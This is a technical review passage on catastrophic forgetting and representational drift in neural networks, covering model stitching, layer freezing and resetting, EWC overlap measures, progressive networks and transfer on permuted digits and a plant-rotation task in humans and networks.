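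The simplest example of drift is two units that trade places. In the old network, (1, 0) stands for a vertical stroke and (0, 1) for a horizontal one. In the new network, these codes are swapped, and the core has changed to match. The new network makes no mistakes, but restoring its old encoder makes it mistake every vertical stroke for a horizontal one and vice versa. Training on a new format can cause this kind of drift because nothing in the loss keeps a code in its original coordinates.

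Representations can also drift without the later layers adapting to match. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) separated the loss of accuracy in continual learning into three parts. The largest came from a misalignment between the readout and the hidden representations, which had shifted during later training. The representations partly kept their geometry, and only a small part of the information was irrecoverable.

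*Model stitching* allows for drift. The experimenter freezes both parts and trains only a simple layer that joins them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes two ways to train this layer. One adjusts it until the combined network does the task well, using either the correct answers or the outputs of one of the original networks as targets. The other, for linear joins, uses least squares to find the matrix that best maps one set of codes to the other.

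The second method suits permuted pixels especially well, because the experimenter has every image in both formats. Let h₁(x) be the old encoder's code for a normal image and h₂(Px) the new encoder's code for the shuffled version. The join is the matrix T that minimises

Σ‖T h₂(Px) − h₁(x)‖²

over some of the images. The experimenter then feeds T h₂(Px) into the old core for images that were not used in the fitting. If the new codes are the old codes in different coordinates, the old core will classify these images well. In the example of the two units that trade places, T simply swaps the two numbers back.

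Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, transplanted layers between small language models without a learned join. One model was trained on simple English stories and four on computer code. Each was scored on how well its internal activity predicted the brain responses of people reading sentences. Parra copied the English model's twelve blocks into the code models. When the code models kept their own embeddings, three scored about 0.07, roughly what untrained models score, and the fourth scored −0.01. When Parra copied the English embeddings too, the first four blocks were enough to match the English model's 0.114. So the blocks depended on compatible embeddings, but Parra points out that without a learned join, a failed transplant could mean either that the representations are incompatible or that the information is missing.

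### When a join proves too little

A flexible join can do the work that the experimenter wants to credit to the network. Take a network whose first layer is linear with an invertible weight matrix W₁, and suppose it has only ever seen normal images. For a shuffled image, the first layer produces W₁Px. Now insert the join T = W₁PᵀW₁⁻¹:

T W₁Px = W₁PᵀW₁⁻¹W₁Px = W₁x

The join alone has undone the shuffle, so the old core receives exactly the code for the unshuffled image and classifies it correctly, even though the network has not learned the new format. For an image of 784 pixels, this join has 784 × 784 = 614,656 adjustable weights. A high score after stitching is therefore weak evidence that the network reused its old representations, unless the same kind of join fails on a network that never learned the new format.

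Research on stitching has run into the same problem in other settings. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces the method to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and describes later work that joined networks trained on the same task under different settings with almost no loss of accuracy, which looked like evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. But in *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small image networks, a join could reach high accuracy even between layers that were far apart, as long as the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the joins found different codes that led to similar answers, rather than reproducing the codes the receiving layer normally gets. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports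 successful stitching between networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task, and agrees that calling such networks similar is misleading.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends fitting the join directly to the codes instead of to the task. This test is stricter, but it can be too strict, because the join may fit poorly when the codes differ in ways that the core ignores. Reporting both kinds of join, each next to the score for a control network, helps show whether either test is too lenient or too strict.

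The same caution applies to a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to a frozen network's internal activity to test what information is there. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of MNIST gets roughly nine out of ten digits right, and it does just as well on shuffled pixels. So a score of 90% on the old format from a hidden-layer probe need not mean that the network remembers anything. The right baseline is the score of a probe on an untrained network of the same size, even when the network being tested has forgotten the format.

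### Freezing and resetting layers

Freezing the core and training only the encoder on the new format tests whether the old core works for that format. If the network learns the new format this way, a solution that reuses the core exists, and gradient descent can find it when only the encoder can change. Training may still reach a different solution when the core is not frozen, so this test cannot replace the swap.

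The experiment also needs to test a frozen core with random weights. A wide random layer produces many different combinations of its inputs, which an encoder and readout can learn to use. Even transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn some tasks with a random frozen core. If the network reaches 94% accuracy with the trained core and 91% with a random one, the trained core contributes little that is specific to the task.

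Parra trained only the embeddings of the four code models on English, keeping all other weights frozen. The models' scores for predicting brain responses rose by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 after the same amount of further training on their own code. This suggests that the frozen layers could make some use of English, though the models did not match the one trained on English from the start. The embedding table also served as the output weights, so training it changed the encoder and readout together.

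Resetting a layer tests whether its old weights help the network learn the new format. Before training on that format, the experimenter gives only one part of the network new random weights. If resetting the core makes learning much slower, the old core was useful. The old pixel connections were not helping if resetting the encoder makes no difference. The reset has to come before the new training because the layers adapt to each other's weights during training, so resetting almost any layer afterwards ruins the output.

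### Relearning and held-out items

Savings are ambiguous after a format change, as the Spanish example showed, because training on the new format also teaches the network the task. The fair comparison is with a network trained only on the new format and then on the old one for the first time.

Testing on held-out items is more informative. Suppose the old format is a vocabulary of 100 words with disjoint inputs. After the network has learned the new vocabulary, the experimenter retrains it on 50 of the old words and tests it on the other 50. If the old words still have their codes and only the core has changed, repairing the core with the first 50 should restore performance on many of the others. If the codes are gone, performance on the others won't recover, because the network can't infer one arbitrary word's code from another word. The test is less conclusive with images, because they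 share pixels and a network that relearns some of them will generalise to the rest.

Held-out items can also test for reuse in the new format. A learner might have learned to form questions only in Spanish, and then see the Italian word "sei" only in statements. If the learner handles "sei" correctly in questions, that ability must come from Spanish, provided nothing in the Italian lessons could have taught it. For shuffled digits, an experimenter could train the network on the digits 0 to 7 in the new format and then test whether it can distinguish a shuffled 8 from a shuffled 9. The test should compare only the outputs for 8 and 9, because training without these digits pushes both outputs down.

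### Control networks

Forward transfer, the gain over a network trained from scratch, does not show why the earlier training helped. Any earlier training can give the weights a better scale or teach the network something general about its inputs. Osgood noticed the same effect in people, who get better at learning lists of nonsense syllables with practice.

Training a network on an unrelated task first helps separate the general benefits of training from the benefits of what the old and new formats have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh network needs 1,000 updates to learn the new format, a network that first learned an unrelated task needs 700, and a network that first learned the same task in the old format needs 300. General benefits of training then explain 300 of the 700 updates saved, and something the two formats have in common explains the other 400. Apart from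 the structure under test, the unrelated task should resemble the old one in every way, including the number of updates and the range of the inputs.

In Dienes and Altmann's *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, half the human participants learned strings of symbols from one set of rules and half from another. Everyone then judged the same mixture of new strings, in which strings that were correct for one half were incorrect for the other. A quirk that made one kind of string look more natural would help one half and hurt the other, so average accuracy could exceed 50% only if people applied something from their own training.

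### An early network with a frozen core

One study combined several of these designs to test a network that carried an *artificial grammar* over to new symbols. An artificial grammar is a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a symbol on each arrow. Following the arrows from start to exit produces a correct string, such as VVTRTVTM. People who memorise some of these strings can later judge whether new strings are correct with better-than-chance accuracy, though they can hardly explain the rules.

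People can also do this, though less well, when the symbols change. In one experiment in *The transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995), people studied sequences of graphic characters and then judged sequences of written syllables. Nobody told them which syllable replaced which character or whether their answers were right. They scored 64.5%, compared with 49.4% for a control group and 70.7% for people whose symbols stayed the same. Their advantage over the control group was therefore 15.1 points, about 71% of the 21.3-point advantage of people whose symbols stayed the same.

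Some of the lost advantage may reflect the difficulty of working out which symbol replaces which. Dienes and Altmann removed this difficulty by using colours and their names. Scores fell only from 67% to about 63%, compared with a fall from about 74% to about 57% for letters and colours, which have no obvious connection. Giving people a known mapping has much the same purpose as adding a join to a network, because mismatched codes can't explain any loss that remains.

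*Mapping across domains without feedback* (Dienes, Altmann and Gao, 1999) extended a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in as context. The extended network learned to predict the next symbol. According to the 1995 account, each symbol set had its own input and output units, and a shared hidden layer recoded both sets before passing them to the recurrent part. After training on the first set, the researchers froze the "core weights", meaning the recurrent weights and the weights between the hidden layers. Only the weights connecting the new symbols to the shared layers could change, and these started at random values.

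The network trained during the test itself. It went through each new string several times, predicting the next symbol and adjusting the unfrozen weights after each error, and its final predictions determined whether the string counted as correct. It was not told which strings followed the rules, and the incorrect strings added noise, but it still learned part of the mapping over about the first dozen strings. Networks whose core had learned the same grammar scored up to 10 percentage points higher than those whose core had learned a different one. This advantage was about 70% as large as it was without a change of symbols, similar to the result in people. The network did equally well on strings in which no symbol appeared twice, so it was not relying only on patterns of repetition.

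The control with a different grammar makes this good evidence that the core had learned something specific to the original grammar that could serve new symbols. The experiment does not test whether a network would keep such a core if training could change it. It also cannot measure interference, because the weights that the old symbols use were fixed while the network learned the new ones, which guaranteed perfect retention of the old symbols.

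What the core had learned was also open to dispute. Redington and Chater argued that people could transfer their knowledge to new symbols without any abstract grammar, by memorising fragments of the old strings and working out which new symbols fit them, as in breaking a code. A similar argument arose about the network after Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could recognise patterns such as "ga ti ga" in new syllables. Marcus's group believed that simple recurrent networks could not do this. Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, trained eight copies of the network on this pattern and eight on patterns like "ga ti ti". With new syllables, the networks' predictions were closer to the strings that followed their training pattern.

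In a reply published with that comment, Marcus objected that the result depended on how one read the network's output. If the most active output unit counted as the prediction, the network did not learn the original pattern consistently. He also objected to the outside mechanism that froze some weights but not others, and to the repeated passes through each string. Finally, he trained the network on "ga ti ga" patterns and then gave it "wo fe wo", so that it came to treat "wo" like "ga" and "fe" like "ti". It then predicted "fe wo fe" less well than "fe wo wo", although "fe wo fe" follows the training pattern. Marcus concluded that the network was matching new words to particular old words instead of applying a rule. In this report's terms, the network reused old codes, but those codes were for individual words.

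Vilcu and Hadley (2003), in *Two Apparent “Counterexamples” To Marcus*, could not reproduce the infant result. They trained 16 networks on each pattern, using the same settings, and measured the distance between prediction and target on new syllables.

| Training pattern | Distance for "ga ti ga" type | Distance for "ga ti ti" type |
|---|---|---|
| "ga ti ga" type | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| "ga ti ti" type | 0.85 | 0.87 |

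Strings of the "ga ti ti" type had the larger error whichever pattern the network had learned. The second row shows that the network did worse on this type in general, so the difference in the first row is not evidence that it transferred its pattern. The failure concerns the simulation of the infants, since Vilcu and Hadley did not rerun the original experiment with the larger grammar.

Vilcu and Hadley also describe a 2002 version by Altmann in which the core was free to change during the test. The networks first learned simple sentences, then one of the two patterns, and still predicted new strings better when these followed that pattern. This comes closer to showing that a network keeps its core without outside help. But Vilcu and Hadley suspect that the early sentences already contained both patterns, and that the later training only made the networks favour the more recent one.

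## Which layers are reused when the pixels are permuted?

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that their networks had kept the first layer and changed the layers above it. Most later measurements on permuted digits suggest the opposite, that the early layers change and the later layers are used for both formats. However, the researchers who found this usually froze some of the weights or penalised changes to them, and networks whose weights were less restricted reused much less.

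### Which weights matter to both formats

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Its penalty is larger for weights that mattered more to the old task, so they needed a score for each weight's importance. They used the Fisher information:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to answer y for image x, and the average is over many examples. A weight has a high score if a small change to it would noticeably change the network's answers. Near a minimum of the loss, the score equals the loss's second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weight moves away from its best value.

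To find out whether two tasks depend on the same weights, they divided each task's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compared the results:

d² = ½ tr(F̂_A + F̂_B − 2(F̂_A F̂_B)^½)

overlap = 1 − d²

F̂_A and F̂_B are matrices of the rescaled scores for the two tasks, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices are diagonal, with one score per weight, the formula simplifies to the sum of √(f_A f_B) over all the weights, where f_A and f_B are a weight's rescaled scores for the two tasks. For example, suppose a layer's three weights have scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for task A and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for task B. Only the second weight matters to both tasks, so the overlap is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The overlap is 0 if the tasks have no important weights in common and 1 if their scores are proportional.

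Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied this to a network with six hidden layers of 100 units. In one comparison, the two tasks differed only in the order of the pixels in an 8 by 8 square in the middle of the image, which is 64 of the 784 pixels. In the other, the shuffled square was 26 by 26, which is almost a full permutation because it leaves out only a one-pixel border that is blank in nearly every digit. The overlap was high in every layer with the small square. With the large one, it was low in the early layers, but the layers near the output still relied on the same weights for both tasks. They explain that the shuffle makes the inputs very different while the labels stay the same.

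Part of the low overlap in the first layer follows from the measure. A black pixel gives its weights no gradient, so weights from pixels that are always black score zero. Shuffling the image changes which pixels contain ink, so the important weights would differ even if the first layer had not changed, or if the network had found the ideal solution and moved every weight to its pixel's new position. Low overlap in the first layer is therefore compatible with both the 2013 inference and its opposite.

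The high overlap near the output is more informative, but a weight can matter to both tasks without serving the same function in both. For example, a hidden unit might respond to loops in normal digits and to an unrelated pattern in permuted ones, and its weight to the output for "8" could be important in both tasks. Swapping the old and new cores, as described in the previous section, would distinguish this from real reuse.

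The network was also trained with the EWC penalty, which favours reuse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that plain SGD forgot the earlier permutations, but did not report the overlap for SGD. The Bayesian network in *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, whose readout stayed fixed across ten permutations, was trained with a similar penalty.

The importance scores are also imperfect. In a separate test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on the Atari game Breakout and added noise to its weights. Adding noise only to weights rated as completely unimportant lowered the game score as much as adding noise to all the weights, with less on the important ones. They concluded that the method underestimates how much some weights matter, so the true overlap between two tasks could be higher than measured.

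### Letting a search decide which layers to replace

A more direct approach is to use an algorithm to choose, layer by layer, whether to keep the old weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learn to Grow* on ten permuted versions of MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 300 units and one set of outputs for all ten versions. For each layer and each new version, the search compared "reuse", which kept a layer from an earlier version frozen, with "new", which trained a fresh layer from random weights. During the search, each layer's output was a weighted mixture of the options, and training adjusted the mixing weights to reduce the error on held-out data. A penalty on the number of added weights discouraged "new". At the end, the search selected the option with the largest mixing weight for each layer.

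For all ten versions, the search replaced the first layer and reused everything else. This is the solution expected from the permutation matrix, with W₁Pᵀ as the new first layer. The search found it even though replacing the first layer requires the most new weights, 784 × 300 = 235,200 compared with 90,000 for each of the other two hidden layers.

Li and colleagues then forced the network to replace only the second hidden layer or only the third, and accuracy was lower in both cases than with a new first layer. They also let the reused layers keep training on each new version, at a small learning rate and with no penalty for changing. Average accuracy after all ten versions was 98.3%, compared with 98.5% when the reused layers stayed frozen. So once the first layer handled the new pixel order, training the later layers further did not improve accuracy.

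Gradient descent doesn't seem to find this arrangement by itself. Li and colleagues gave the other methods ten times as many units in the first hidden layer, enough in principle to hold a separate encoder for each version. Plain SGD still averaged 72.5% accuracy across the ten versions, while EWC reached 96.8%.

The search shows that a trained core can serve ten formats, but to pick the right first layer, the system needs to be told which permutation each image comes from, information an ordinary network doesn't have. All three arrangements reused a trained core, so the comparison doesn't show how much better a trained core is than a frozen random one.

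When the same search started from a 26-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, it reused most layers for CIFAR-100, which also contains photographs, but replaced most layers for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Permuted digits look nothing like normal digits, but they needed only one new layer because they have the same structure as the old task once the network undoes the shuffle. Omniglot differs from ImageNet in content as well as appearance.

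### Networks with room to spare learn the task again

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, let networks reuse later layers without forcing them to. They trained an on/off switch for each weight along with the weights themselves, with a penalty that turned off any weight the task did not need. After the network had learned one permutation of MNIST, they froze the weights it was using, gave the others new random values and trained it on the next permutation with new switches. They always reset the first layer and left it unfrozen, so that the network could undo the new permutation there and reuse the later layers unchanged.

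Sharing weights between permutations became common only when the network ran out of free weights, which happened first in the output layer because it is the smallest. However, the network shared many weights in its later layers when the switches for old weights had about an 88% chance of starting on and those for unused weights had about a 27% chance.

The setup may exaggerate networks' tendency to learn from scratch instead of reusing old weights. The old weights were frozen and the free ones could adapt, so using the free weights was an easy way to lower the loss. In ordinary training, the old weights can change too, and the network does not receive fresh random weights for each task. Still, the result shows that gradient descent does not necessarily use an existing core that could serve the new format.

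Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues shows the same thing without a sequence of tasks. They trained a network to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. They then found and removed the weights it needed for the first pair. In a fully connected network, accuracy on the second pair was still 94%, so the network had in effect learned addition twice. When a network instead learned addition and multiplication with the same input and output units for both, it shared more weights in its first and last layers than in between, even though the operations are different.

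They conclude that networks share weights where tasks have inputs or outputs in common, and that the similarity of the computation matters less. If so, the overlap near the output on permuted digits would come partly from the ten output units that all the versions use. They suggest that reusing a module is difficult because the network must bring the new data into exactly the form that the module expects. The weights that route the data to the module also transform it, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty learning the routing without disrupting the transformation.

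### When the classes change instead of the inputs

If a new pixel order mainly requires changes near the input, new classes of images in the same format should mainly require changes near the output. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) tested this in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* with three types of convolutional network. The networks learned to distinguish five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with a separate set of outputs for each group.

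Each layer's activity before and after the second task was compared using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which equals 1 for identical representations. CKA does not change if the units swap places or the codes rotate, so it tolerates this common kind of drift. The layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest layers during the second task, which made little difference to how well the networks learned it. After the second task, they also reset groups of layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers recovered much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers recovered far less. Resetting the highest layers combined new early layers with old later ones, so the recovery means that the early layers still produced representations the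 old later layers could use.

In a second pair of tasks, the output categories stayed the same but the images changed. The networks sorted CIFAR-100 images into broad categories such as "aquatic mammals", which contained, for example, dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. The deeper layers again changed the most, so new inputs do not always lead to changes near the input. Dolphins and whales share the same kinds of edges and textures, so the first layers can keep working, whereas shuffling the pixels makes those layers' features useless. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst when tasks were moderately similar, which a later section discusses.

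Li and colleagues' architecture search findings are consistent with the result for new classes. When they split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes, the search always gave each new group a new final convolutional layer and reused the rest of the network. They suggest that the fully connected layers above it were reused because they were large enough to handle the new classes.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC and rehearsal both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the deeper layers stable. Some of the overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured near the output may therefore be an effect of the EWC penalty.

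*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) supports the finding about deeper layers. It concludes that forgetting is worse in deeper layers, based on a theoretical analysis of how much representations change after allowing for the best linear map between the old and new codes. Experiments on image datasets confirmed this. The analysis also predicts that wider networks forget later, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues saw almost no effect of width on forgetting, even when the number of parameters varied by a factor of about ten. However, they measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task, not as a change in representations.

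*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes an image transformer in which a last-layer feature that responded to flat surfaces, such as floors, was important for the first task but had faded by the fifth. A feature for what seems to be the same concept was then important in a middle layer. This is one example, but it suggests that a concept can disappear from one layer and still be available in another, which a comparison of matching layers would miss.

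On permuted digits, *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* measured the average code for each digit just before the readout, over thirty versions. The angles between the ten average codes changed only mildly from version to version, but each digit's readout weights became less and less aligned with its average code. This happened with plain training, EWC and two other methods, though it levelled off early in those two. The paper's explanation is that plain training turns the readout towards the newest version, whereas EWC holds the readout in place while the codes move away from it.

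### Flipped, zoomed and noisy Pong

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tested milder changes of format than full shuffles or new classes. They altered the picture in the Atari game Pong by mirroring it, shrinking and shifting it, changing the background colour or adding a fixed pattern of noise. Their system learned each variant with a new network, or "column", and froze the old column's weights so that it could not forget anything. Each layer of the new column received input from the layer below in both columns, so it could use the old features or ignore them.

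"Progressive Neural Networks" measures where the new column relied on old features by calculating the Fisher information for the units' activity instead of for the weights. For each layer, it gives the share of the game-playing network's sensitivity that came from the old column.

| Change | Mostly reused | Learned anew |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to mirrored left-right | both convolutional layers | the fully connected layer |
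| Normal to zoomed | first convolutional layer | second convolutional layer |
| Normal to noisy | most later features | part of the first convolutional layer |
| Noisy to normal | all the visual layers | little of the visual processing |

Mirroring an image permutes its pixels, but here the first layer did not have to change because neighbouring pixels remain neighbours. A small detector for the ball still works when the ball appears on the other side of the screen. Mirroring does change where things are, and the fully connected layer depends on position. A full shuffle breaks up the neighbourhoods, and a fully connected network adapts to it most easily by changing its first layer. The layer that has to change therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the change of format.

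The first layer trained on clean images did not work well on noisy ones, but the first layer trained on noisy images also worked on clean ones.

Rusu and colleagues measured the benefit of the old column as the average score during training, relative to a fresh network (100%). Their two-column system averaged 209% over the Pong variants. But a system whose frozen first column had random weights averaged 134%, so roughly a third of the gain came from having a second column. A pretrained network in which only the output layer could change averaged 35%, because variants like these usually required changes to the visual layers, the fully connected layer, or both.

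### Which layers should change

These experiments show which layers change, but not which layers should change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on a large dataset, then adapted them to a small amount of new data, with all but one block of layers frozen in each run.

Lee and colleagues extend the rewriting trick for permuted pixels to inputs multiplied by any invertible matrix A. If a network with two layers of weights, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), solves the old task perfectly, and the new inputs are x′ = Ax with the same correct answers, then replacing B with BA⁻¹ solves the new task perfectly without changing v. They also prove that changing only v can fail, because the frozen first layer may discard information that the new inputs carry. If instead the inputs stay the same and the answers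 are all multiplied by a constant, changing only v is always enough, but changing only B may not be.

The experiments on real images followed the same pattern. The table gives accuracy on the new data for the best single block and for training all the weights.

| What changed | Example | Best block to train | That block only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the images | CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage | first | 82.8% | 79.9% |
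| Kinds of object within each class | different vegetables under "vegetables" | middle | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Labels | CIFAR-10 with the label numbers reversed (0 becomes 9) | last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Link between label and a misleading cue | hair colour, which went with gender in the old data | last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one block of a network, then retrained different parts of the network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, retraining everything gave 87.8%, and retraining only the last layer gave 33.7%.

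Freezing the other layers helped because there were few new examples. The advantage of training only the first block shrank as more were added. In a two-layer linear network, full training can provably do worse because it changes the last layer to fit the new examples. The last layer then no longer matches the first on inputs that the network used to handle but the new examples do not cover. This is the same kind of damage as in the Spanish example, where learning "sei" changed the output weights that "eres" also used.

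These results measure performance on the new data, not retention of the old. A network that changes its first layer to handle damaged images could easily become worse at clean ones. Blur and noise are also local, so the first layers of a convolutional network can largely correct them, but those layers could not undo a full shuffle. For permuted digits, the strongest support for changing the first layer is still the proof together with the search by Li and colleagues.

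### Do early tasks set the direction of later changes?

The studies above test which layers change, while *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network's representations keep moving in the same directions from one task to the next. The researchers took four image networks pretrained on ImageNet and taught them groups of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes one after another, with rehearsal of old examples. After each task, they gave the network the same images from the first task and recorded how its representations of them had moved.

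From the movement during the second task, they found the 8 to 24 directions that accounted for most of it across several training runs. They call the space spanned by these directions the *scaffold*. For later tasks, they calculated the share of the movement that lay within it:

coverage = ‖DU‖² / ‖D‖²

Each row of D is one image's movement minus the average movement across all images, and the columns of U are the scaffold's directions. In separate training runs, the scaffold's directions had higher coverage than comparable random directions at every later task, for all four networks and both datasets.

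This effect could arise because the pretrained network moves more easily in some directions, whatever it learns. To test this, Deng and colleagues took copies of a network after its first task, gave them different second tasks, and then trained them on identical data. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, the later movement favoured the scaffold from the copy's own second task over the scaffold from the other copy's. The effect therefore depends partly on what the network learned early. The two scaffolds still overlapped by 44% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 14% to 59% on CIFAR-100.

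They then penalised movement within the scaffold while the network learned its final task. Accuracy on the new classes, averaged over five epochs, was 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points lower than when they suppressed a similar amount of movement in random directions. When they used the same penalty strength for both, penalising the scaffold still gave lower accuracy on average, but the difference was clear in only five of the eight combinations. Accuracy on the old classes improved in two combinations, fell in one and showed no clear change in the other five.

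Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found a similar drawback when they held old representations in place during rehearsal. The representations drifted less, but the networks learned later tasks less well.

Deng and colleagues studied new classes in the same image format and measured only the final codes before the readout. If their result extends to format changes, a network's later codes would tend to move along directions set by its earlier formats, and preventing this would slow learning of a new format. Nobody has yet tested this with permuted pixels, where the early layers would also have to change.

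## Does a learned rule carry over to new inputs, and what happens to the old rule?

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave each task its own input units. This avoided the overlap that shuffled pixels cause, so one task could affect the other only through shared weights. They controlled exactly how much the two tasks had in common, and trained people and small networks on the same tasks.

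### The plant task

The learner sees a plant and marks its position on a ring, first for summer and then for winter. Within a task, every plant's winter position is the same angle away from its summer position. If the rule is 120° clockwise, a plant at 40° in summer is at 160° in winter. Feedback after each answer shows the learner the correct summer position before the winter question, so a learner who knows the rule can place a new plant correctly in winter on the first attempt.

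Task A had six plants, and task B had six new ones. Nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. The groups differed only in the rule for task B.

| Group | People | Rule in task B | Example, if rule A is 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 103 | unchanged | 120° |
| Near | 101 | 30° off | 90° or 150° |
| Far | 101 | 180° off | 300° |

Each of the two tasks had 120 trials, with six plants shown in two seasons over ten rounds. Learners were then retested on the task A plants, with feedback for summer but not for winter. (The methods section lists 120 retest trials, but the stated total of 300 leaves only 60.) Learners never got winter feedback on one task A plant, so their winter answers for it show whether they could extend the rule to an untrained case.

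Accuracy on each trial was 1 − error/180°, so random answers average 0.5. Holton and colleagues measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. Unlike forward transfer, this measure compares learners' scores with their own earlier scores.

To measure interference, they took the angle between each plant's summer feedback and the learner's winter answer at retest. They fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped curves on the circle to these angles, one centred on rule A and one on rule B. The interference score is the weight of the rule B curve, which ranges from 0 if the learner went back to rule A to 1 if rule B had replaced it. The score has no meaning for the Same group, whose rule never changed.

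### What the networks did

The networks had 12 input units (one for each plant), 50 hidden units, and four outputs for the cosine and sine of the summer and winter angles. They were linear, with two layers of weights, so they had an encoder and a readout but no core. Holton and colleagues trained one network for each of the 305 people, on the same sequence of trials that person saw, repeated 100 times in each phase. The starting weights were very small.

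At the switch to task B, the Same networks kept their accuracy. The Near networks lost 0.17, almost exactly what a learner would lose by applying rule A to the new plants (30 ÷ 180 = 0.167). The Far networks scored 0.94 below the Same networks, far worse than random guessing. They must also have been applying rule A, which put nearly every answer on the wrong side of the ring. The Far group's poor transfer score therefore means that the old rule carried over but was wrong for the new plants.

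The order of the two groups reversed at retest. The Near networks applied rule B to the old plants, with an interference score of 1.0, while the Far networks went back to rule A and showed no interference.

Holton and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden layer, first counting the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its activity across all the plants. Learning task B left this number unchanged in the Same and Near networks and doubled it in the Far networks. They also measured the smallest angle between any direction in the plane that held the task A codes and any direction in the plane that held the task B codes, called the *principal angle*. It was 0° in the Same and Near networks and 90° in the Far networks. The Far networks had built a separate representation for the new rule, and their loss stayed flat for a while before it fell, as it had at the start of task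 A.

### Why the opposite rule gets a plane of its own

The geometry follows from the way the outputs encode the ring. A plant at summer angle s under rule r has the target

t = (cos s, sin s, cos(s + r), sin(s + r))

which is the same as

t = cos s · (1, 0, cos r, sin r) + sin s · (0, 1, −sin r, cos r)

For a fixed rule, the two bracketed lists of numbers don't change, so the targets of all possible plants lie in one plane in the four-dimensional output space, and each rule has its own plane.

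To find the angle between the planes of two rules, take a target for rule A with summer angle s and a target for rule B with summer angle s′, and let δ be the difference between the rules, r_B − r_A. Their dot product is

cos(s − s′) + cos(s − s′ − δ) = 2 cos(δ/2) cos(s − s′ − δ/2)

Every target has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between two targets is their dot product divided by 2. This cosine is largest when s′ = s − δ/2, where it equals cos(δ/2). Every target is therefore at an angle of δ/2 from the nearest target under the other rule, so the angle between the planes is also δ/2, half the difference between the rules.

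For example, a plant at 40° in summer is at 160° in winter under a 120° rule. The closest target under a 150° rule is a plant at 25° in summer and 175° in winter, which is off by 15° in each season.

| Group | Difference between rules | Angle between target planes | Share of a new target's squared length in the old plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0° | 0° | 100% |
| Near | 30° | 15° | 93% |
| Far | 180° | 90° | 0% |

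These angles explain how the networks learned. A new plant's code (its column of the encoder) starts close to zero. Its gradient is the output error multiplied by the transposed readout, and after task A the readout produces outputs only in the rule A plane. The first summer correction therefore moves the code into the hidden plane that the old plants use. The unchanged readout then turns that code into a winter answer that follows rule A.

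In the Same group, no further change is necessary. In the Near group, only about 7% of the new target's squared length lies outside the old plane, so the code grows quickly in that plane. Once the code is no longer zero, the readout also gets a gradient and tilts from the rule A plane to the rule B plane. The old plants' input units are silent, so their codes don't change, but those codes lie in the same hidden plane and pass through the tilted readout. Rule B sets the winter angle of every output in the rule B plane, so the old plants now follow rule B too. The hidden planes can therefore be at 0° when the target planes are at 15°, because the readout tilted instead.

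In the Far group, the summer and winter corrections to a new plant's code point in opposite directions within the old plane and cancel out. The code stays near zero, so the readout gets almost no gradient either, and learning stalls. Learning restarts through tiny random weights in hidden directions that the old plants' codes don't use, so the old rule survives.

In *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) prove a general version for deep linear networks. A layer's gradient is the product of the activity reaching it from below and the error signal reaching it from above, so the layer changes only where both are present. In a network trained from small weights, this gives four cases.

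| New item | Layers that change at first | Plant group |
|---|---|---|
| familiar input, familiar kind of output | all | none |
| new input, familiar kind of output | first | Same |
| familiar input, new kind of output | last | none |
| new input, new kind of output | none | Far |

The Near group is a mixture of Same and Far. Bindra and Panwar give a three-layer example in which a new item needs one output that the network already uses and one that it doesn't. The first layer changes and connects the new item to the old pathway. The last layer then adds the missing output through that pathway, and the old item starts producing it too.

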